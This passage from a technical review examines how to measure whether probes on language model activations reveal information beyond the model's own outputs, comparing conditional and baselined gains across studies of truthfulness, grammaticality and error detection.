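I_V(R → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | R)

H_V(Y) is the lowest loss without R. With balanced true and false labels, that is one bit per statement, since the best prediction is 50% for every statement. If the best linear classifier lowers the loss to 0.4 bits, the activations contain 0.6 bits of V-information about truth. If V is the set of all functions, V-information is ordinary mutual information.

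Processing can't increase mutual information, but it can increase V-information by making a label easier to predict. When layer 15 of a model has more linear V-information about truth than layer 5, the layers in between have made truth easier to predict with a linear probe. The amount of V-information always depends on V. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that a representation can encode a label in a highly nonlinear form, so that mutual information is high but usable information is low. If a linear probe only matches the host model, another kind of decoder may therefore still show a gain.

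A real probe learns from limited data, so on average its loss on new items is somewhat above the lowest possible. A probe trained on few labels therefore tends to underestimate the V-information in the activations.

### Two probes or one probe with both inputs

All the gains so far compare two separate predictors. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, call this baselined probing and propose an alternative, in which one probe receives the baseline and the representation together. Their baseline was a word's embedding before it has any context. With the host's output scores as the baseline instead, the two measures are

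baselined gain = score(activations) − score(host scores)

conditional gain = score(host scores and activations together) − score(host scores)

Here "score" can be accuracy, AUROC or log-likelihood. With log-likelihood, the conditional gain estimates the conditional V-information:

I_V(activations → Y | host scores) = H_V(Y | host scores) − H_V(Y | host scores, activations)

In conditional probing, the activations only need to supply information missing from the host's scores, so a decoder can score far below the host and still contribute. Suppose the host assigns high probability to the correct answer on 800 of 1,000 true-or-false statements and exactly 50% to each answer on the other 200. With random guesses on those 200, its expected accuracy is 90%. A decoder that is right on all of the 200 but at chance on the 800 has an accuracy of 60%, so the baselined gain is −30 points. But adding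 the decoder's score to the host's log-odds gives the correct answer on all 1,000 statements, because the host's log-odds outweigh the decoder's score on the 800 and are zero on the 200. The conditional gain is therefore 10 points.

If both probes are the best in their family, the conditional gain is at least as large as the baselined gain, because the combined probe could ignore the host scores. In practice, the conditional gain is sometimes smaller, because the combined probe has more weights to learn from the same data.

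Hewitt and colleagues used the difference between the two measures to revise an earlier conclusion about ELMo. Its first layer had seemed better than its second for predicting parts of speech, with a baselined gain of 0.20 bits compared with 0.16. When both probes received the word embedding as an input, the gains were 0.22 and 0.20 bits, which halved the gap between the layers.

Another approach divides R² among the predictors. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) predicts whether a model will answer correctly from five measures, including two probes and two measures of output confidence. It averages each measure's contribution to R² over every order in which the measures could enter the regression. In an invented example where R² is 0.30 for the host scores, 0.32 for the activations and 0.36 for both, this method would give the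 activations 0.19, the average of 0.32 and 0.06. Only 0.06 of that is a gain over the host scores, and the other 0.13 is half of the R² that the two share.

### Testing a conditional gain

If a researcher adds one new predictor to a logistic regression, the likelihood-ratio test uses the log-likelihood gain directly:

likelihood-ratio statistic = 2 · n · (log-likelihood gain per item, in nats)

The threshold is again 3.84, so with 1,000 items a gain of 0.002 nats per item is enough. Here the gain is measured on the same data that the regression was fitted to.

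Many studies instead test the difference in AUROC with DeLong's test, which can miss a real gain or indicate a false one when one model contains the other. Vickers, Cronin and Begg (2011), in *One statistical test is sufficient for assessing new predictive markers*, simulated medical studies with 500 patients. When the new predictor was useless, DeLong's test found an effect less than 1% of the time, well below the intended 5%. When it was useful, the likelihood-ratio test detected it about 60% of the time in one set of simulations, compared with about 10% for DeLong's test. Vickers and colleagues fitted and tested their models on the same patients. Zeng and colleagues used cross-validated predictions from two separately trained models and found that DeLong's test gave too many false positives, at a rate of 21%.

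The likelihood-ratio test assumes far fewer predictors than items, so it doesn't work with thousands of raw activation values as predictors. One solution is to train the probe on separate data, then add its single output score to a regression on new items.

### Five kinds of output information

Li and colleagues provide the most thorough measurement of a conditional gain. They tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on two cybersecurity tasks. In open recall, the model reads the description of an attack technique or software weakness and writes its catalogue identifier. An answer counts as an error if it contains an identifier that isn't in the catalogue. The other task is multiple choice. The probes read a layer 70% of the way through the model, at the tokens of the identifier or the answer letter.

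The baseline combines five blocks of information, and only one of them comes from the host's probabilities and samples. For Qwen, each block alone gave these AUROCs for detecting errors:

| Predictor | Open recall | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Which identifier or letter the host gave | 0.9826 | 0.4884 |
| Length, format and similar features | 0.6662 | 0.5329 |
| Text of the answer | 0.9286 | 0.5304 |
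| Token scores and agreement between samples | 0.8023 | 0.8256 |
| Text of the prompt | 0.6456 | 0.5783 |
| All five combined | 0.9889 | 0.8198 |
| Activations | 0.9438 | 0.8292 |

Li and colleagues combined the blocks by stacking. They trained a logistic regression on each block, then trained another on the five resulting scores. To add the activations, they gave this final regression a sixth score from a probe. The activations therefore enter as one number, so their thousands of dimensions can't swamp the other blocks. The final regression was trained on scores for items that the block regressions and the probe hadn't trained on, since their scores on their own training items would look too reliable.

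For the evaluation, they split the data into five folds, kept all answers to the same prompt together, and repeated the procedure three times. They calculated confidence intervals from 20,000 grouped bootstrap samples. These intervals reflect the choice of test questions but not the variation from retraining the probes, so they are probably somewhat narrow. The main results, again in AUROC, were:

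| Model and task | Baseline | Activations alone | Both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, open recall | 0.9889 | 0.9438 | 0.9905 | +0.0016 |
| Llama, open recall | 0.9712 | 0.9148 | 0.9752 | +0.0040 |
| Qwen, multiple choice | 0.8198 | 0.8292 | 0.8487 | +0.0289 |
| Llama, multiple choice | 0.7465 | 0.7916 | 0.8061 | +0.0596 |
| Llama, multiple choice, full response in the baseline | 0.7689 | 0.7916 | 0.8075 | +0.0387 |

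All five intervals are above zero. On open recall, the activations alone do worse than the baseline by about 0.05, but they still add a little to it. On multiple choice, they beat the baseline by 0.009 for Qwen and 0.045 for Llama. In every row, the conditional gain is larger than the difference between the two standalone scores, so that difference would have understated what the activations add.

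The gains on open recall are tiny partly because there was little room for improvement. Qwen's baseline was only 0.0111 short of a perfect AUROC. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes dividing a gain by the headroom, which is the difference between how well simple inputs can predict and how well all the available information can. In one of Garg's experiments, the test data changed so that it revealed less about a hidden quantity. The conditional gain fell from 0.58 to 0.31, but the headroom also halved, and the probe still recovered 0.95 of it. Judged by the conditional gain alone, the model's representation would have seemed to get worse.

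In the results from Li and colleagues, the activations close about 14% of the gap between the baseline and a perfect AUROC on open recall for both models, and 16% for Qwen and 24% for Llama on multiple choice. With the full response in the baseline, Llama's share is 17%. The two tasks differ much less in these shares than in raw gains. The shares are rough because the available information may not allow perfect prediction, in which case the real gap would be smaller.

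The high baseline on open recall is also weak evidence of what Qwen knew. A classifier trained on the identifier alone reaches an AUROC of 0.9826 because it can learn which identifiers don't exist, and the same identifiers can appear in the training and test data. Qwen's token scores and sampling agreement reach only 0.8023, far below the score from its activations. But the activations come from the identifier's own tokens, so the probe may be memorising identifiers too.

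Li and colleagues tried to keep every identifier on one side of the split and found that 99.2% of the records were linked through shared prompts or identifiers. They then divided the identifiers into five blocks and redefined the labels within each. On this task, the baseline fell to 0.8094 and the gain rose to 0.0285, about the same as on multiple choice. The result suggests that the near-perfect baseline relied heavily on repeated identifiers, although the new task isn't quite the same prediction problem.

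### How a weak baseline inflates the gain

On multiple choice, Li and colleagues also removed the token scores and sampling agreement from Qwen's baseline. The gain, which is the combined predictor's AUROC minus the baseline's, rose from 0.029 to 0.257, although the activations were the same. The baseline's AUROC fell from 0.8198 to 0.5684 because the remaining blocks contained almost nothing about whether Qwen was right. The combined predictor's fell only from 0.8487 to 0.8251 because the activations could replace most of the missing information.

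Most of the 0.257 is therefore information that the host expressed in its probabilities and samples. A study that compared a probe only with text would count all of it as information found in the activations. The combined predictor did slightly worse than the activations alone, at 0.8292, so the four weak blocks added noise. For Llama, removing the same block raised the gain from 0.060 to 0.222.

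Adding information to the baseline can shrink the gain in the same way. The original baseline included only the text of the option that the host chose. Qwen usually answers with a single letter, so including its full response made little difference. Llama typically adds about 900 characters of explanation, and including them raised its baseline by 0.022 but the combined predictor by only 0.001. This removed about a third of Llama's gain, because a simple word-based classifier could get the same information from Llama's response.

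Adding inputs to a baseline can weaken it, because combining blocks can lose information. On multiple choice, Qwen's block of token scores and sampling agreement reached 0.8256 alone, while all five blocks together reached 0.8198. The gain from activations is therefore 0.023 over the single block, compared with 0.029 over all five. Li and colleagues checked for such losses before interpreting any gain, and allowed the combined baseline to fall at most 0.02 below any single block. The baseline that gave the gain of 0.257 failed this check.

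The gain also depends on how well the probe extracts information from the activations. A small neural network added only 0.0045 on Qwen's multiple-choice questions, and its interval included zero, although its training was limited. A better probe does not necessarily add more. On open recall, turning each identifier into a sentence about whether it exists raised the AUROC of the activations from 0.9438 to 0.9780, but the conditional gain grew only from 0.0016 to 0.0043.

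### Adding log-probability to a probe

A researcher can also run the test in reverse, starting with the activations and adding the host's log-probability. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, did this for six base models with one to nine billion parameters. They trained a linear probe for grammaticality on 50,000 sentences from news and books, and on copies they had damaged by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. On three English benchmarks, the probe distinguished good sentences from bad ones better than the length-normalised log-probability did. Log-probability was better at distinguishing plausible sentences from implausible ones when all of them were grammatical, so the probe hadn't just learned to detect odd sentences.

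When Wang and colleagues added log-probability to the probe as an extra input, it brought no consistent improvement. This reverse test doesn't measure the gain over the host directly, but the two are connected:

score(both) − score(host) = [score(both) − score(activations)] + [score(activations) − score(host)]

If the first bracket is close to zero, the conditional gain is about the same as the probe's ordinary lead over log-probability. On these benchmarks, then, the activations appear to contain most of the information about grammaticality that log-probability provides, plus some that it doesn't.

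Two further measurements fit this reading. The rank correlation between the probe's scores and log-probability was mostly between 0.2 and 0.5, so the probe wasn't just a rescaled copy of log-probability. A linear model also recovered much of the log-probability from the activation at the last token, with an R² between 0.51 and 0.68.

The combined probe showed no improvement in the reverse test, but a different combination might have done better. The probe learned how much weight to give log-probability from artificially damaged sentences, and the best weight for real grammatical errors could be different. A regression with thousands of activation values and a penalty on large weights may also give too little weight to a single extra input.

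### Across questions and within a question

Whether a probe beats log-probability can depend on which sentences are compared. On a Dutch benchmark, Wang and colleagues tested how well a probe on Llama-3.1-8B and the model's log-probabilities each separated all the good sentences from all the bad ones. The probe had an AUROC of 0.65 and log-probability had 0.62. When they compared each good sentence only with its own minimally altered bad version, log-probability was right 84% of the time and the probe 77%. The same reversal occurred in all four models tested on Dutch. Obscure topics and rare names affect log-probability, which distorts the ranking across all sentences, but the effect cancels out within a pair.

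Probes that predict whether an answer will be correct have a similar problem, since they can score well across questions just by detecting which ones are hard. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) instead uses within-problem AUROC, which is how often a successful attempt gets a higher score than a failed attempt at the same problem. This holds difficulty constant, but it can exclude much of the data because only problems with both successful and failed attempts count.

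Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, made both comparisons on Ouro-RLTT, a model with 2.6 billion parameters that passes every token through the same 48 layers four times. The model solved logic puzzles that give some facts and rules and ask whether a statement is true, false or unknown. Kirin's probe read the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning, before it had stated an answer, and predicted whether the eventual answer would be right. Across questions, the AUROCs were:

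| Puzzles and baseline | Baseline | Activations alone | Both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set, log-probabilities | 0.515 | 0.758 | 0.758 | +0.243 |
| Second set, log-probabilities | 0.530 | 0.683 | 0.683 | +0.153 |
| Second set, log-probabilities and question features | 0.681 | 0.683 | 0.734 | +0.053 |

The question features include the length of the prompt and the number of steps in the proof. Adding them to the baseline cut the gain on the second set by about two thirds and left an interval of −0.006 to 0.109, which includes zero. Whether the interval included zero depended on how the software broke ties when assigning questions to folds. It excluded zero in 16 of 31 random orderings.

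In the first two rows, the score for both inputs together equals the score for the activations alone. Kirin traced this to a step that compressed 24,576 activation values together with a few baseline features. In an earlier set of puzzles, the baseline features kept only 0.011% of the weight, so the combined probe used almost only the activations. The gains in the first two rows are therefore in effect baselined gains. For the last row, Kirin compressed only the activations and added the baseline features afterwards.

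This baseline uses the average and minimum log-probability of the 48 tokens that the model wrote. These measure how predictable its opening words were, not which answer it favoured. Prompting the model for its answer at that point might give a stronger host score.

In 73 pairs of answers to the same puzzle, one correct and one incorrect, the probe scored the correct answer higher 74% of the time (interval 64% to 83%), compared with 52% for the log-probabilities and question features. Puzzle difficulty can't explain this gap, because it is the same for both answers in a pair. But a TF-IDF classifier given the same 48 tokens was right on 75% of the pairs, so the information was also available in the visible text.

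Kirin then found that the probe's success was related to how soon the model would commit to an answer. In a larger set of 237 pairs, which includes the 73, the wrong answer came sooner in 185. The probe was right on 76% of those pairs, but on only 52% of the remaining 52. It may therefore be detecting signs that the model is about to commit to an answer prematurely, rather than whether its reasoning is sound.

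The within-question result hasn't carried over to other settings so far. The probe was right on 53% of 253 pairs from GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and on 57% of 102 pairs with another version of Ouro. Both intervals include 50%, but they are wide enough to allow for a modest effect.

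## Evidence from factual questions: do models know more than they say?

Much of the work on whether language models encode more factual knowledge than their answers show builds on Burns and colleagues, who looked for truth in a model's activations without using labels. This removes the most obvious unfairness in comparing a probe with the model's own predictions, because the probe can't learn the task from labels.

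### Finding truth without labels

Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), starts from yes-or-no questions. The researcher writes out each question twice, once answered "Yes" and once answered "No", and records the activation at the end of each version. Subtracting the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" version, and likewise for "No", removes most of the difference that comes from the last word itself. A linear probe then gives p⁺, the probability that the "Yes" version is true, and p⁻, the probability that the "No" version is true. Training minimises the average over questions of

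[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities sum to one. The second penalises the probe for hedging with 0.5 on both.

This training splits the questions into two groups without determining which group should get the answer "yes". Burns and colleagues chose whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy on the test set, so they used the labels once. On 400 independent questions, that choice alone would raise the accuracy of a probe that guesses at random from 50% to about 52% on average.

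The probe beat the models' threshold-adjusted answers by an average of 4 points, but the gap varied by model. The probe led by 12.7 points on T5, 5.7 on GPT-J, 2.2 on DeBERTa and 1.7 on UnifiedQA, and trailed by 2.2 on RoBERTa. Without T5, its average lead would be just under 2 points. The probe's results varied less with the wording of the prompt, with a standard deviation of 3.2 points across prompts compared with 6.1 for the adjusted answers.

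The ten datasets also contain few factual questions. Most are about the sentiment of a review, the topic of a text, whether one sentence follows from another, or how a story ends. BoolQ has factual questions, but it supplies a passage to answer them from. The results are therefore weak evidence about facts a model has stored.

Adding wrongly answered questions to the prompt lowered UnifiedQA's accuracy but not the probe's. This is only limited evidence that the model knew more than it said. Burns and colleagues found that models behaved similarly when the earlier questions had correct answers, so the unfamiliar prompt may have caused the drop. The probe also held up only when it read UnifiedQA's encoder, the part that processes the prompt. When it read the decoder, which writes the answer, the probe's accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5%.

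### What the unlabelled direction tracks

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe can minimize the CCS loss without tracking truth. It can track any yes-or-no feature of the questions instead, such as whether a question mentions an animal. Such a probe answers "yes" to every question that mentions an animal, with p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0, and "no" to every other question, with p⁺ = 0 and p⁻ = 1. Its loss is zero, the lowest possible value, because the two probabilities always sum to one and the smaller is always zero.

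The proof doesn't show that a linear probe could represent every such feature, or that training would find it. So Farquhar and colleagues tested what CCS learns in practice, mainly using movie reviews and Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. When they ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random, the probes' accuracy on the reviews' sentiment fell to 50%, and many probes identified the random word perfectly instead. When the prompts included the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes predicted her opinion rather than the review's sentiment. An instruction-tuned model showed an equally clear effect only when the prompt repeated the opinion several times.

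The activations still separated positive from negative reviews in these experiments, but less prominently. CCS seems to find whichever feature is most prominent once the difference between "Yes" and "No" is removed, and *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that this feature may not be knowledge. A result from Burns and colleagues fits this explanation. They used only the direction in which the differences between paired activations varied most, with no consistency requirement. This method was 70.1% accurate, compared with 71.2% for CCS.

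A researcher who has labels can solve this particular problem by training the probe directly on correctness. Most later studies of factual questions do this, which gives the probe training that the host model lacks.

### Confabulation, deception and heterogeneity

*Cognitive Dissonance* examines why a trained probe can be more accurate than the language model's own answers. It compares linear probes with the answers of GPT2-XL and GPT-J, and defines three kinds of disagreement. In confabulation, the model is confidently wrong and the probe is unsure. In "deception", the model is confidently wrong and the probe is confidently right. The researchers kept this word from earlier work and don't claim that the models intend anything. In heterogeneity, the model does better on some questions and the probe does better on others, so the probe is more accurate overall if it does better on the larger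 group.

They used three datasets: BoolQ, the science questions of SciQ (reduced to two options each), and CREAK, a set of true and false claims written by crowdworkers. The last column below averages the two predictors' probabilities, with a weight chosen on 500 validation examples:

| Dataset and model | Host | Probe | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ, GPT2-XL | 61.8% | 62.9% | no improvement |
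| BoolQ, GPT-J | 61.8% | 62.5% | 62.7% |
| SciQ, GPT2-XL | 76.1% | 78.8% | 79.7% |
| SciQ, GPT-J | 84.1% | 88.6% | 90.5% |
| CREAK, GPT2-XL | 51.1% | 63.5% | no improvement |
| CREAK, GPT-J | 50.4% | 71.0% | 71.3% |

Most disagreements occurred where the language model or the probe was uncertain. On BoolQ and SciQ, confident contradictions were rare, and the model was right where the probe was wrong nearly as often as the reverse. Only CREAK had a significant number of "deception" cases, and the probe also made many errors on that dataset.

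The results on BoolQ and CREAK are hard to interpret because the hosts did badly on both. On BoolQ, the two hosts have identical scores, close to the 62% that always answering "yes" scored in tests by Abbas and colleagues, so they may have been giving nearly the same answer every time. The probes did barely better. On CREAK, the hosts were close to chance. The researchers used one prompt per experiment and thought better ones probably exist, especially for CREAK. Better prompts would substantially change the mix of disagreements.

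The number of "deception" cases depends on the host's calibration, because the definition requires the host to be confident. The probes were well calibrated, as expected after training on labels, while GPT-J's own answers were poorly calibrated on BoolQ and CREAK. Suppose a host gives its answers 90% confidence but is right only half the time. Platt scaling, fitted on the labels used to train the probe, would lower its confidence to about 50%, and its errors would no longer count as deception. Without a recalibrated host, we can't tell how many of the CREAK cases would still count.

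SciQ gives clearer evidence because the probe and the model's own output were both well above chance. For GPT-J, the probe was 4.5 points more accurate than the model's output, and combining the two increased that lead to 6.4 points. The additional 1.9 points came from useful information in the output that the linear probe had missed, although the probe also found some that the model didn't express.

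The researchers also fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct question-answer pairs. The fine-tuned model was 6.9% more accurate than the probe on SciQ and 4.0% more accurate on CREAK. On BoolQ, the probe was 1.7% more accurate, which implies that the fine-tuned model scored only 61 to 62%. That is no better than always answering "yes", so the fine-tuning probably failed there.

### Hidden knowledge as a ranking

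*Inside-Out* provides the most careful definition of the claim and the largest test of it. For one question and one way of scoring answers, it defines knowledge as

K = share of (correct answer, wrong answer) pairs in which the correct answer scores higher

K is averaged over questions, and a question counts as fully known if every pair is in the right order. An internal score may use the model's activations, while an external score may use only its token probabilities. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if the average K of some internal score exceeds that of every external score by more than a margin that allows for chance.

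In one example, the question is which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine with the same number, and Gemma-2-9B's scores for the candidate answers show some confusion between the two:

| Answer | Probability | Length-normalised | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (correct) | about 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (correct) | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
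| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | about 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | about 0 | 0.041 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs in the right order | 3 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

The probe gets a perfect K even though it gives every answer a probability below 0.5, because K depends only on how the answers are ranked. K counts a tie as a failure, whereas AUROC would count it as half a success. Here P(True) loses one pair because of the tie at 0.980, so if ties are common, part of the probe's lead comes from how K treats them.

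The questions come from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and ask the model to name a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a musician's record label or a book's author. These answers are hard to guess and seldom ambiguous. The researchers tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on about 1,700 questions each. They sampled 1,000 answers to every question. For 64% of questions, the samples didn't include the database's answer, so the researchers added it. Another language model judged which answers were correct, and a hand check of 1,080 judgements indicated that it was over 99% accurate.

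The three external scores were the answer's probability, its length-normalised probability, and P(True). P(True) was always the best of these, but the probe beat it in all 12 comparisons, covering every model and every type of question. The average relative gap was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. A rise in K from 0.50 to 0.70, for example, would be a relative gap of 40%. All the differences were significant in paired t-tests, which account for the choice of questions but not for the choice of external scores.

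For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 samples were wrong. In about one in six of these, or 9% of all questions, the probe still ranked the correct answer above every wrong one once it was added to the candidates. In 7.2% of all questions, the probe did this and the model gave the correct answer a probability below 1%. The counts for the spouse questions imply an average of roughly 200 different candidates per question, so random scoring would rarely rank the correct answer first, except on questions with few candidates.

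### Could the labels explain the gap?

The probe was trained on 2,000 questions, each with one correct and one wrong answer, and its layer was chosen using about 200 more. *Inside-Out* states that both sets were used only to train the internal score. The external scores had no fitted parameters, and their prompts contained no solved examples.

The probe didn't learn the tested facts from its labels, because the researchers removed questions that appeared in both the training and test data and made sure a marriage in the training data couldn't reappear in the test data with the spouses swapped. They also trained the probe only on questions the model answered correctly, so that it would learn to distinguish between answers and not just recognise questions the model can answer.

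But the probe may have learned the surface form of correct answers from its training examples. Each correct training answer was the model's most probable answer and matched the database's wording exactly. The wrong ones were sampled at a temperature of 2, which makes unlikely answers much more common. A probe could learn from this to prefer names worded exactly as in the database, as are the correct answers that the researchers added to the candidates. In the Volvo example, even a rule that prefers answers sharing a word with the question would get all eight pairs right. A classifier trained on the text of the questions and answers would show how much such cues contribute, but *Inside-Out* compares the probe only with the three external scores.

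Fitting a threshold or a Platt scaling with a positive slope wouldn't help the host here, because neither changes the order of the answers. The labels could help if they were used to fit a logistic regression that combines all three external scores, or as solved examples in the P(True) prompt. Another candidate is to show other sampled answers in the prompt, which Anthropic found improves P(True). All of these would count as external scores under the definition.

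The definition of hidden knowledge requires a probe to beat every external score, and no experiment can test them all. Taken literally, the requirement may be impossible for a probe on the final layer to meet, since the full list of token probabilities normally contains the same information. The definition therefore needs a limit on how complicated an external score may be, and the amount of hidden knowledge depends on that limit. *Inside-Out* showed that one trained probe beats three untrained scores. It also tested numerical confidence ratings from the models, which did poorly.

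Differences between the models also suggest that the size of the gap depends heavily on the external scores. The researchers attribute Llama's small gap to P(True), which did much better than the other two external scores on that model. For Gemma, which has the largest gap, they merged the system and user parts of the P(True) prompt into one message because Gemma doesn't support a system prompt. Merging the question-answering prompt in the same way hadn't worked well enough, so they had written a new one. Gemma's 57% gap may therefore be partly due to a poor verification prompt.

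The gains were much smaller when the researchers used the scores to choose one answer from the 1,000 samples:

| Method of choosing | Llama | Mistral | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable token at each step | 22.1% | 18.8% | 22.7% |
| Most common answer | 23.7% | 19.7% | 22.6% |
| Highest answer probability | 23.6% | 20.0% | 23.2% |
| Probe | 25.4% | 22.0% | 23.7% |
| Probe, with the correct answer added | 34.5% | 33.9% | 27.6% |

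Choosing answers by probe score was 0.5 to 2.0 points more accurate than choosing them by answer probability. Gemma gained the least, although it had the largest gap in K. Adding the correct answer to the candidates also helped Gemma least. This comparison omits P(True), the strongest external score, so we don't know whether the probe would have chosen better answers than the model's own judgments of correctness.

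### Detecting errors, and transfer between tasks

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) reported some of the hints that *Inside-Out* set out to test. They let four models answer questions freely and trained probes on the models' activations to predict whether each answer was right. Their main finding was that how well the probes predict this depends on which token the activation is taken from. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city...", the best activation to use is the one at the end of "Hartford", rather than the one at the last word of the response.

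The table gives AUROCs for two of the models on three of the ten datasets. TriviaQA is a set of trivia questions, and Winobias tests whether gender stereotypes affect how a model interprets pronouns. The host column is the best of the six scores reported from token outputs and P(True):

| Model and dataset | Best host score | Probe on last token | Probe on answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, TriviaQA | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
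| Mistral, Winobias | 0.59 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Mistral, math | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3, TriviaQA | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3, Winobias | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3, math | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.95 |

The probe on the answer always has a higher AUROC than the model's own scores, but on the factual questions of TriviaQA the difference is 0.10 for Mistral and only 0.04 for Llama. A probe on the last token would have done worse than Mistral's best score. Token position also matters for the model's own scores, since restricting the lowest token score to the answer's tokens raised Mistral's AUROC on TriviaQA from 0.63 to 0.75. The probe's largest leads are on Winobias, where a trained probe might do well just by recognising sentences that go against a stereotype, if those are the ones the model gets wrong.

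Testing a probe on a different task from the one it was trained on makes the comparison fairer, because the probe can't have learned the new task's conventions from labels. Orgad and colleagues did this for every pair of their ten datasets. Most of the AUROCs were above 0.5, but the probes for Mistral rarely had a higher AUROC than the lowest token score, which needs no training. The AUROCs above 0.5 therefore might not reflect a general representation of truth.

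This was despite two advantages Orgad and colleagues gave the probes: they chose the layer and token that worked best on the test dataset, and when a probe's AUROC fell below 0.5, they scored it as if its predictions were reversed. Probes still transferred to some extent between datasets that require similar skills, such as TriviaQA and questions about movie roles. That transfer is better evidence for a shared signal about factual recall than a high score on the training task, but it doesn't support a single representation of truth for every kind of question.

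Orgad and colleagues also used the probe to choose among 30 sampled answers. Accuracy rose on all three datasets they tried, by 30 to 40 points for some kinds of questions. They took this as a sign that a model can encode the correct answer while repeatedly giving a wrong one. But the largest gains were on groups of questions that they had defined by the model's failures. In one group, the same wrong answer makes up at least half of the samples, so choosing the most common answer always fails and almost any other method would look better. They compared the probe's choice with the most common answer, a random one and the model's default answer, but not with the answer that had the highest P(True).

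### Answers that the models wrote themselves

A probe may also do well because the false statements are too easy to spot. In *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) closely reproduced Azaria and Mitchell's results but objected that many of the false statements were implausible, such as one saying that the zebra flies.

To make the task harder, they chose false statements to which the model itself gave high probability. They kept a fact only if its true version was among the 10% of candidate sentences with the lowest perplexity (low perplexity means high probability). They then drew the false version from candidates whose perplexity was less than 10% above that of the true one. The best average accuracy fell from 83% on the original statements to 77% on these pairs for Llama 2-7B, and from about 71% to 65% for OPT-6.7b.

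The probes therefore still picked up some signal when log-probability was nearly useless. But Servedio and colleagues had selected the statements to make log-probability useless, so outperforming it would mean little. Comparing the probes with P(True) would be more informative, because P(True) doesn't depend directly on how probable the statement's words are.

In Servedio and colleagues' second test, the models wrote the statements. Each model answered TriviaQA questions ten times each, and the researchers kept the questions it got right about half the time. Llama's answers to one question included both "Arthur was married to Guinevere" and "Lancelot was married to Guinevere". This produced about 5,000 statements per model, half of them true. GPT-4o mini labelled the statements by comparing them with the known answers. The researchers trained the probes on statements from 13 quiz sources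 and tested them on the remaining one.

Average accuracy was 56% to 59% for Llama and 56% to 58% for OPT, depending on the layer. Adjusting the threshold didn't improve it. Results on two other question sets were similar. Each question had about as many right answers as wrong ones, so the probe had to distinguish between them and couldn't use the question's difficulty as a shortcut.

These results seem to conflict with *Inside-Out*, where probes ranked answers to the same question well. The difference could be because Servedio and colleagues used older models, gave the probe the statement without the question, and kept only questions on which the model was split. Their probe was also a neural network with three hidden layers, which could easily overfit a few thousand statements. They don't report how well the models judged these statements when asked, so the probe's 59% accuracy could still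 be higher than the models' own.

### Recall or truth

In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) propose a reason why some errors are easier to detect than others. If a model has learned little about Brenda Johnston and guesses that she was born in Portland, its activations may show that it is guessing. If it says that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, it is using a strong association between Obama and the city. Cheang and colleagues argue that activations mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something about the subject, not whether its answer is true.

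They tested this on 12,293 prompts based on Wikidata. To classify an error, they blocked the model's attention to the subject's name and measured how much the output probabilities changed. An error was "associated" with the subject if the probabilities changed more than they did for the average correct answer, and "unassociated" otherwise. Llama-3-8B gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones. Mistral-7B's numbers were similar.

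The researchers trained probes on 1,000 correct answers and 1,000 errors of one kind, then tested them on 200 of each. These are the average AUROCs over five random splits:

| Predictor | Llama, associated | Llama, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Answer probability | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
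| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

Unassociated errors make up about 84% of Llama's mistakes, so they dominate any ordinary test of error detection. The probe detects them very well, but so does the host's own answer probability, which scores only 0.07 lower for Llama and 0.03 lower for Mistral. The number of people who view the subject's Wikipedia page works almost as well, without using any activations. A probe on another model's activations might pick up the same information about popularity.

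The associated errors are much harder to detect, but the probe improves most on the answer probability here. Its AUROC is higher by 0.20 for Llama and 0.17 for Mistral, or by 0.18 and 0.09 if the answer probability is reversed when its AUROC is below 0.5. The activations thus contain some information about truth that the answer probability lacks, though too little for reliable detection. Cheang and colleagues didn't test prompts that ask a model for its confidence, such as P(True), which might close some of this gap.

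Their definitions make some overlap between associated errors and correct answers inevitable, since they selected associated errors for depending on the subject as strongly as correct answers do. They checked this by altering the activations at the subject's name and at the last token, and both positions mattered about as much for associated errors as for correct answers. A fine-tuning experiment also suggests this overlap. After training on 1,000 questions that led to unassociated errors, Llama refused 82% of such questions. When the training used associated errors instead, it refused only 33% of the questions that led to them, so giving it the labels didn't enable it to detect most of these errors either.

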